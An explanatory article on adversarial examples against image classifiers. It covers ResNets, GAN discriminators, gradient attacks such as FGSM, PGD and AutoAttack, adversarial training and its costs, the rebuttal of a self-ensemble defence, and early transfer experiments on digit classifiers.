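# Transferable adversarial examples and the brittleness of ResNet classifiers and GANs

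## Classifiers, residual networks, GANs and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually in a way people hardly notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the typical case, a neural network that names the objects in photographs gets the original right and the altered copy wrong, though a person can see no difference between them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same altered image. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker make the image on their own network and use it against someone else's.

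Residual networks, or ResNets, which recognise images, have this weakness. So do parts of generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which produce images.

### From pixels to class scores

A network receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each is a whole number from 0 to 255 before any rescaling. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) fed the first ResNets crops of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

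The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional layer, the same small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, slides over the whole image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The last layer gives one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read these as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the network's answer.

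The loss measures how wrong a network's answer is during training. For classifiers, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A network that assigns 0.9 to the correct label has a loss of about 0.1, and one that assigns 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to compute the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient and repeats this over many images.

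The chain rule can also give the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. This gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Nudging every value in the direction that raises the loss makes the image steadily harder for this particular network to classify. Most attacks by someone who has the weights start from this gradient.

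Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an argument for why tiny changes to an image can be enough, using a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs. Suppose the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker shifts each input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. For an image with 150,528 inputs, a shift of 4/255 of the brightness range moves the score by about 2,360 times m. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

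Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples in deep networks too, since designers choose components that behave almost linearly and are easy to train. The argument is persuasive as an account of why such images can exist, but it is harder to explain why unrelated networks fail on the same image. One rival explanation is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, one image can mislead both.

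This research repeatedly uses two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The version of ImageNet used in its recognition challenge since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks.

### The residual block

In 2015 the leading ImageNet networks had between 16 and 30 layers, and the obvious next step was to add more. But when He and colleagues trained two "plain" networks on ImageNet, the one with 34 layers had a higher validation error (28.54%) than the one with 18 (27.94%). Overfitting cannot be the reason, because the deeper network also had a higher error on the training images.

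On paper, extra depth should never hurt training accuracy. Copy the 18-layer network, let the 16 additional layers pass their input through unchanged, and the deeper network matches the shallower one exactly. Such a solution exists, but the training procedure failed to find anything as good. He and colleagues suspected that a stack of nonlinear layers has trouble learning to do nothing, and they changed the building block so that doing nothing is easy:

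z(i+1) = z(i) + F(z(i))

Here z(i) is the block's input, z(i+1) is its output, and F is two or three convolutional layers. The skip connection carries z(i) past those layers to the addition, so the layers only have to learn a correction, the "residual" that gives the network its name. If no correction helps, training can push the weights in F towards zero, and the block then outputs its input unchanged.

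Skip connections reversed the order without adding parameters, giving 25.03% error at 34 layers and 27.88% at 18. ResNet-50 reached 22.85% and a 152-layer version 21.43%. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues also found that layer responses were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks and shrank further as the ResNets got deeper, which fits the picture of many small corrections.

ResNet-50 has one convolutional layer, then 16 blocks of three layers each, then a final layer that produces the 1,000 scores. At the few points where the data change size, a small learned projection replaces the plain skip connection.

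A year later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the design does to gradients. Apply the block formula repeatedly, and the output of a late block L equals the output of any earlier block l plus the sum of all the corrections in between. Differentiating gives

∂loss/∂z(l) = ∂loss/∂z(L) × (1 + ∂(sum of corrections)/∂z(l))

The 1 comes from the skip connections, which carry the gradient from block L back to block l without passing it through any weights. The formula is exact only if nothing follows the addition. The original block applies a ReLU after it, so the formula is an approximation for the 2015 networks.

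They then changed the skip connections in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose normal error was 6.61%. Halving the signal on every skip connection made training fail, which they defined as an error above 20%. Halving both the skip signal and the correction gave an error of 12.35%. Replacing the skip connections with small learned convolutions gave 12.22%, even though the convolutions could in principle have learned to copy their input. Training error also rose, so the problem was optimisation rather than what the network could represent.

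This is good evidence that very deep ResNets need a clear path. It is weaker evidence about why plain networks fail, because the 2015 experiments found gradients of healthy size in plain networks too, and He and colleagues did not determine the cause. The formula also applies to the gradient an attacker computes with respect to the pixels. That gradient travels back through the same blocks, so it too has a direct route and a route through the weights.

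### Generator and discriminator

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is a real photograph from the training data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

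Both networks work on one quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images values near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images values near 0. The generator G is trained to minimize V and the discriminator D to maximize it, so the objective is written min_G max_D V and called minimax. In practice, training alternates between one or more discriminator steps and one generator step. Early on, generated images are so poor that the discriminator classifies them as generated with near certainty, so the second term gives the generator almost no gradient. The usual remedy is to train the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead.

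Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. What is the best possible discriminator? Take one image x, and write p_data for the density of real images at that point and p_g for the density of generated ones. The image's contribution to V is p_data × log D + p_g × log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D(x) = p_data / (p_data + p_g)

The best discriminator outputs 0.9 for an image that is nine times as likely to come from the data as from the generator. It outputs one half where the two densities are equal, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the output as moving towards 1 as the data dominates and towards 0 as the generator dominates. Substituting this discriminator into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ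 and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and the best discriminator then outputs one half for every image.

The proof allows D and G to be any functions. Real networks can represent only a limited family of functions, and "Generative Adversarial Nets" states that its proofs do not cover them. A trained discriminator approximates the ratio above, and the approximation can be poor on images unlike any in its training data.

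A GAN's discriminator is an image classifier with two classes, real and generated. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs gives its training objective as the standard logarithmic loss, averaged over the two kinds of image. Like any other classifier, it has a gradient with respect to the pixels, and the generator learns only from the gradient that passes back through the discriminator to the generated image. There is no reason to expect a discriminator to be free of the weaknesses that attacks exploit in other classifiers.

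### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In a GAN, "adversarial" describes a game in which two networks are trained against each other to produce a generator. An adversarial example is a single input optimised against a trained model whose weights stay fixed. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) groups the two under one "adversarial idea" but notes that their objectives differ. People were already confusing them when Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the original GAN paper, which includes a paragraph distinguishing them.

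In the same paragraph, the authors worried that GAN training could be inefficient, because adversarial examples show that a classifier can confidently recognise a class in an image with none of the features a person would look for. A generator might therefore fool its discriminator without making anything realistic.

"Adversarial training" is the most confusing of the overlapping terms. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* uses it to mean training a GAN's generator and discriminator against each other. In research on adversarial attacks, particularly on ResNets, it means training a model on adversarial examples that are generated against it during training.

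### Budgets, attacks and scores

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would prove nothing, so experiments set a perturbation budget, written ε. The most common budget caps the change to any single pixel value. In symbols, the largest |x′ − x| over all values must not exceed ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one; mathematicians call this largest difference the ℓ∞ norm. Every value may use its full allowance at once. (Some experiments use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, which permits a large change in a few places.)

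Brightness values come in steps of 1/255 of the full range. With ε = 4/255, a value of 120 may end up between 116 and 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the range. With ε = 16/255, it may end up between 104 and 136, a shift of at most 6.3%, which can leave a visible grain in smooth areas such as sky. Some papers, including *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), give this budget as ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. How visible a change is also depends on the dataset. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used 0.25 of the range on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and people could still read the digits easily because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink.

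Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights, and either sends the model many queries or makes the adversarial example on a different model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the victim. The example transfers if it also fools the victim. Wu and colleagues call the victim the "target model", a common term that is easily confused with targeted attacks. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "teapot" for a picture of a dog. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, which makes it much easier on ImageNet, where each image has 999 wrong labels.

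The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. For a targeted attack, researchers normally count only those that receive the chosen label. The rate also depends on the starting images. Wu and colleagues started with 5,000 ImageNet images that all their surrogates classified correctly, but they did not require every victim to do the same, so the success rate may include mistakes the victims would have made without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

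Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, as the MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate. Their fast one-step white-box attack caused an ordinary network to misclassify 89.4% of adversarial examples, a robust accuracy of 10.6%. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, raising robust accuracy to 82.1%. But adversarial examples made for the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the white-box attack, even though they were made without access to that network's weights. The white-box attack had evidently missed some effective perturbations, so 82.1% was too high. Robust accuracy measured with any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

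## Attacking a ResNet-50 with full access, and training it to resist

An attacker with a ResNet-50's weights can compute the pixel gradient, but still has to use it to make an adversarial image within the perturbation budget. The standard methods, from oldest to newest, are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack. Researchers adopted each newer attack because it found adversarial examples that the older one missed.

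### One step along the gradient

FGSM changes the image once:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

In this formula, y is the correct label, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative. Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up if a higher value raises the loss and down if a lower one does. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the sign instead of adding it.

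The attack can ignore the size of the gradient because the budget caps each value separately, so a pixel with a tiny gradient can change by the full amount without reducing how much the others can change. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other change within the budget would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM, the one-step attack used for the MNIST figures above, from this linear approximation. In those MNIST tests, the undefended network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%.

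### The linear argument in numbers

Suppose that each of the 150,528 weights in the simple linear model above has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. With ε = 4/255, the attacker can shift the output by

150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6

if every change follows the sign of its weight. If the signs are random, the typical size of the shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

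√150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06

The chosen perturbation shifts the output 388 times as much as random noise of the same size. To match it, the noise would have to change each value by about 1,550/255, or six times the entire brightness range. If the output is a class score and the other scores stay fixed, a rise of 23.6 multiplies the softmax odds of that class against any other by about 18 billion, while a rise of 0.06 multiplies them by 1.06. This is why a network can tolerate camera noise and still fail on a chosen perturbation of the same size.

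The shift of 23.6 depends on the value 0.01, and it matters only relative to the gaps between class scores. An ordinary image's score is also a sum of 150,528 terms, so larger weights may widen those gaps too. The argument doesn't establish how large the gaps are in a trained network.

The linear explanation has a more direct problem in deep networks. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within regions of the input space where the same ReLUs stay switched on. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM copy do not share such a region, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had described that explanation as generally accepted,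 even while proposing a rival.

That rules out the literal version but not a looser one. A surface made of many short flat pieces can still climb fairly steadily in one direction, and FGSM would hardly work if the slope at the starting point were no guide to the slope further on.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an FGSM error rate on ImageNet of around 63–69% for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. A linear unit's output would shift sixteen times as far at ε = 32 as at ε = 2, yet the error rate barely changes. One big step in the initial direction evidently goes past many of the inputs that the network would misclassify.

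### Many small steps

The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), and the method goes by the names iterated FGSM (I-FGSM) and basic iterative method:

x(0) = x

x(t+1) = Clip( x(t) + α × sign(∇ₓ loss(x(t), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. After every step, Clip keeps each value within ε of its original and inside the valid brightness range. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value of 120 can climb to 124 in four steps, and then stays there however often the gradient pushes it up. If changes elsewhere in the image flip the sign of this pixel's gradient, the value comes back down, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

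Madry and colleagues gave the method its current name, projected gradient descent (PGD), and a cleaner description in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They treat the attack as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss over all images within the budget. PGD is the textbook method for such problems, and it is "projected" because each step ends with a move back to the nearest allowed point. FGSM is then the special case of a single step with α = ε. In practice PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and people use "PGD" and "I-FGSM" almost interchangeably.

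The iterated attack is a better test than single-step FGSM of how a network holds up against someone with its weights. However, when Kurakin and colleagues photographed their adversarial images, the FGSM perturbations survived the camera better than the iterated ones, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

An undefended residual network scores about zero on that test. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 and found that its robust accuracy fell to about zero by a budget of around 3/255. The paper also averaged the scores of ten separately fine-tuned ResNet-18s, which helped against weak attacks but still left robust accuracy at about 0% at 8/255. A standard ResNet-50 has the same skip connections and is between these two models in depth, so its robust accuracy at 4/255 should be at or very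 near zero.

### AutoAttack

If PGD uses too few steps, or a step size that suited a different model, the attack is weak and overestimates robust accuracy, which can't be detected from the result alone. PGD can also fail when a network is extremely confident, because the softmax saturates and the gradient of the usual logarithmic loss becomes too small to guide the attack, even if an adversarial example is close by.

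Croce and Hein (2020) addressed both problems in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual loss and a step size that adapts as the attack goes along.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss. It divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant therefore changes nothing, and a network can't protect itself by being overconfident.
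- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran them on more than 50 models from recently published papers. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

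*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The network correctly classifies 85.04% of clean images, 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under PGD with 20 steps, 47.51% with 100 steps and 44.28% under AutoAttack. The weights are the same, so the 12.7-point gap between FGSM and AutoAttack comes only from the difference in attack strength.

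Defenses can also rank differently under different attacks, so testing with PGD alone can be misleading. The same comparison includes an add-on called CIFS, which suppresses channels that seem to carry non-robust features. It raised the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 51.30% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 43.65%.

### Training as a min-max problem

If PGD approximately solves the attacker's problem, the defender can put the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

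min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation δ of each image for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on x + δ instead of x, with the correct label. Each batch therefore goes through PGD before the weights are updated. The two steps have to alternate because every update changes which perturbations are worst.

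Adversarial training with ten PGD steps, as in the ResNet-18 just described, takes about eleven forward and backward passes per update instead of one. On ImageNet, people often use only two or three steps. The training also doesn't provide a proof of robustness, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. A network trained on one-step examples can learn to resist that one step and little else. The MNIST network above shows signs of this, because it did worse on examples made for another network than on FGSM itself.

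*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists clean and robust accuracy for 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, all tested on the same 1,000 validation images with ε = 4/255. Some appear below, with the year of the training recipe where the paper lists more than one version.

| Model | Kind of network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
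|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (2020) | residual | 70.5 | 40.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (2024) | residual | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| ResNet-101 | residual | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| Swin-B (2022) | transformer | 75.3 | 38.8 |
| Swin-B (2024) | transformer | 79.1 | 53.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | newer convolutional | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Wide ResNet-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with twice as many channels in the middle layer of each block. Transformers such as ViT and Swin cut the image into patches and compute each patch's features partly from those of other patches. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several design choices borrowed from transformers.

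Of the 1,000 images, the 2020 Wide ResNet-50-2 classifies 705 correctly without an attack. AutoAttack makes it misclassify 305 of those, or 43%. That leaves it with 40% accuracy under attack, a large improvement on the starting point of about zero. The 2024 Swin-B classifies 791 correctly without an attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify 260 of those, or 33%.

It is tempting to read the table as a story about architecture, with residual networks at the bottom and transformers at the top. The two Swin-B rows spoil that reading. They share an architecture and differ by 14 points, and a third Swin-B on the list, also from 2024, reaches 57.7%. ConvNeXt-L is convolutional and does nearly as well as Swin-L. The ResNet-101 had a shorter and simpler training schedule than the ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and it has fewer than a quarter of the parameters of the two large models. How much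 of the gap would remain if a ResNet got the same size and the same recipe, these numbers can't say. (With 1,000 images, each accuracy also carries a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little.)

PGD and AutoAttack rank networks like these by robustness in almost the same order. Across 17 of the models, Reznik and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.994 between accuracy under 100-step PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack. They also found that robust classifiers still label many images outside the perturbation budget differently from people.

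*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improves accuracy under random perturbations too, with little or no additional downside. Training on random perturbations does much less for worst-case accuracy. The linear example suggests why, since a network can learn to control the 0.06 effect of a random perturbation while barely reducing the 23.6 effect of the worst one.

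### What robustness costs, and who leads

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of undefended networks with that of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. Papers on robust models usually omit this comparison. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack. Their clean accuracy is on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of undefended networks with the same architecture. The average loss is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

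Bunzel also compares against the best undefended classifier of any architecture, which puts the ImageNet accuracy loss at 17.9 points. Part of that gap exists because few people train the largest and best architectures adversarially, so the same-architecture figure is a better estimate of the loss caused by the defence itself. However, many of the CIFAR architectures counted as the same are only closely related, and restricting CIFAR-100 to the ten exact matches lowers the loss to 14.0 points. On ImageNet the matches are exact, but several of the undefended accuracies come from an old training recipe, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

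As of July 2026, models using MeanSparse, a 2024 method, ranked first on RobustBench for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations of its internal features around their average. The top ImageNet model was a Swin-L with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Residual networks still led on the smaller CIFAR images. A 94-layer Wide ResNet had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a 70-layer one had 75.13% and 44.78% on CIFAR-100.

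The newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted. After a decade of work, the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard still misclassifies one image in four when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy, so a defence that doesn't need it would be valuable. In August 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan, then both at Google DeepMind, proposed one for ResNets, based on how attacks affect different layers. They attached a small linear classifier to each layer of the ResNet-152 and attacked the network's final answer at 8/255. The classifiers on the last few layers were fooled completely, but most of those on earlier layers still classified the image correctly. Attacking an early layer had little effect on the late ones.

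Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence first stacks four versions of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and adds random noise, small shifts and colour changes. They took this idea from the constant small movements of the human eye. Classifiers at many of the network's layers then each produce a set of class scores, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores into one prediction.

CrossMax keeps one layer with extreme scores from deciding the outcome, as it easily can with an average. Suppose two layers score "dog" 5 points above "car", and an attacker pushes a third layer to score "car" 30 points above "dog". The average then favors "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves "car" with 0, −5 and −5 and "dog" with −30, 0 and 0. It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, here 0 for both. Finally, it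 takes the middle value for each class, or the third-highest when there are many layers. Here "dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −5, so "dog" wins.

Without adversarial training, a combination of three such ResNet-152s scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, with ε = 8/255. The leaders on RobustBench at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding a little adversarial training raised the scores to 78.13% and 51.28%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so their standard error is about four points, but they were still striking. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they optimised an image to look like a given class to the network, it looked like that class to people too, which is a known trait of robust models.

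In November 2024, four researchers published the first attempt to check these results, reporting that an attack built for this defence drove its accuracy to nearly zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation had reached about 30/255 after four rounds, and after 20 it could reach 160/255, more than half the brightness range. The four researchers acknowledged the mistake in December.

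They then fixed the code and joined forces with a second group that had been testing the defence separately. In the corrected version of Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, a second, standalone script checks the finished images. They trained the ResNet-152 defence with the published code and made the attack stronger one stage at a time:

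| Attack (ε = 8/255, 100 test images) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, but made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with further tuning and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Worst case over this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

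So AutoAttack reproduced the original kind of result, which was wrong because of gradient masking. The gradient no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples, although they exist. The random noise makes the loss jump about from one evaluation to the next. CrossMax makes this worse because each class's score depends on whichever layer ranks third, and that layer changes as the image changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this variability as a strength. It does hinder an attacker who follows the gradient naively, but replacing CrossMax with a plain average gives a smooth surrogate, and adversarial examples made on that surrogate transfer to the real defence.

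A simple test would have shown earlier that the original evaluation was too weak. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the last layer so that every image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, then ran the same evaluation. The evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

The fair comparison is for one self-ensemble, whose accuracy under attack fell from about 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Nobody has run the same attack on the three-model combination that scored 72% or the adversarially trained version that scored 78%, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release those models. A larger version that uses all 54 layer classifiers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attacks, which stayed within the budget. He called that number preliminary, and a stronger attack could only lower it.

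Fort also objected to the scoring. He showed a lecture audience two images on which the attack had succeeded, a house now classified as a road and a sea classified as a mountain. When given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same ones as the network. If a perturbation changes what people see, it seems odd to count the network's new answer as an error. This is a good objection for images of 32 by 32 pixels, where a perturbation of 8/255 can matter. But two images and a short list of classes are weak evidence, and in Zhang and colleagues' examples some perturbations resemble the new class while others look like noise.

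Even on the most generous reading, the defence is far less effective than the adversarial training it was meant to replace. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Gonçalves and colleagues trained adversarially keeps 44.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about four times what the much deeper ResNet-152 with the defence kept under a proper attack.

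## The first transfer experiments and attacks on commercial systems

A company selling image recognition doesn't release its network's weights, so an outsider can't run PGD on the network directly but can try a transfer attack. Researchers began measuring how often adversarial examples transfer in 2013. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) put the share that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the surrogate, the victim and the dataset. Most of the early rates come from handwritten digits, small networks and large perturbations, so they don't predict how a current classifier would do.

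### Shared errors on handwritten digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and ran the first transfer tests. They searched for the smallest perturbation that made a classifier give a wrong answer, then tested whether it also fooled other networks or was an accident of a single training run.

They checked this with six MNIST digit classifiers: three linear ones, two small networks with two hidden layers each, and one built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For each classifier, they altered the training images until that classifier got every one wrong, then tested the other five on them.

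The two small networks give the cleanest comparison because they made no errors on the unaltered images. The network with 100 units per hidden layer misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the network with 200. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the images made for the smaller one. The root-mean-square change to a pixel was about 0.06 of the brightness range in these images. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network.

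Some of the other rates look inflated. One linear classifier misclassified between 21% and 35% of the images made for other models, but it already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong. Such errors can also inflate the fooling rate, the usual measure today, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim.

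Szegedy and colleagues then split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. This time they altered test images, first by the smallest amount that caused a misclassification and then by a larger amount in the same direction.

| Test images | Errors by A (%) | Errors by B (%) | Errors by C (%) |
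|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Smallest change that fools B | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Smallest change that fools C | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise of about the same size (0.06) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Change for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Change for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Change for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

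The smallest changes give only weak evidence of transfer between training sets. C misclassified 5.9% of A's adversarial examples, against 2.4% with noise. The enlarged perturbations are conclusive, since they caused error rates of 22% to 50% between models trained on different halves of the data, while noise caused less than 3%. They also show that the training data mattered more than the layer sizes, because A and B, which shared their data but not their layer sizes, failed on 96% or more of each other's enlarged examples.

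The smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate is a poor choice for transfer because it moves the image only just past the surrogate's decision boundary. If the victim's boundary lies slightly further out, the image won't cross it.

None of the networks in these tables is convolutional. Szegedy and colleagues ran only informal experiments on convolutional networks, using AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

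### Other kinds of classifier

Neural networks resemble one another in how they compute and how they learn, so perhaps transfer is peculiar to them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this on MNIST with five kinds of classifier. Besides a neural network, they used:

- logistic regression, which applies a softmax to weighted sums of the pixels;
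- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between classes;
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about pixel values;
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image.

They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of one another's adversarial examples, and neural networks misclassified at least 49%. The other kinds of model were somewhat more resistant.

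Adversarial examples often transferred just as well between different kinds of classifier. An SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate. When all five classifiers voted, the committee still misclassified up to 44.14%.

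In most of these tests, the perturbation could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range or more, at least 16 times the 4/255 budget that researchers now use on ImageNet. The attack on decision trees made a much smaller total change than the others, so the rates with a tree as surrogate aren't comparable with the rest.

All five classifiers worked directly on pixels. Before deep learning, engineers usually computed features with hand-written rules and gave those to the classifier, and many older systems still work this way. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether such features filter out adversarial perturbations. They used the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides a greyscale image into cells and records the strength of the edges in each cell along a few directions. Their basic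 version reduces an image of 64 by 64 pixels to 384 numbers. A summary this coarse might plausibly lose a perturbation of 4/255.

Hsain and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network without skip connections, on CIFAR-10 and used it as the surrogate. They attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree, two SVMs and a small neural network, all trained on HOG features. The four classical classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy on examples made with FGSM, a one-step attack, at a perturbation size of 4/255. AlexNet, which takes pixels as input, lost 14.4%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features provide no inherent defence.

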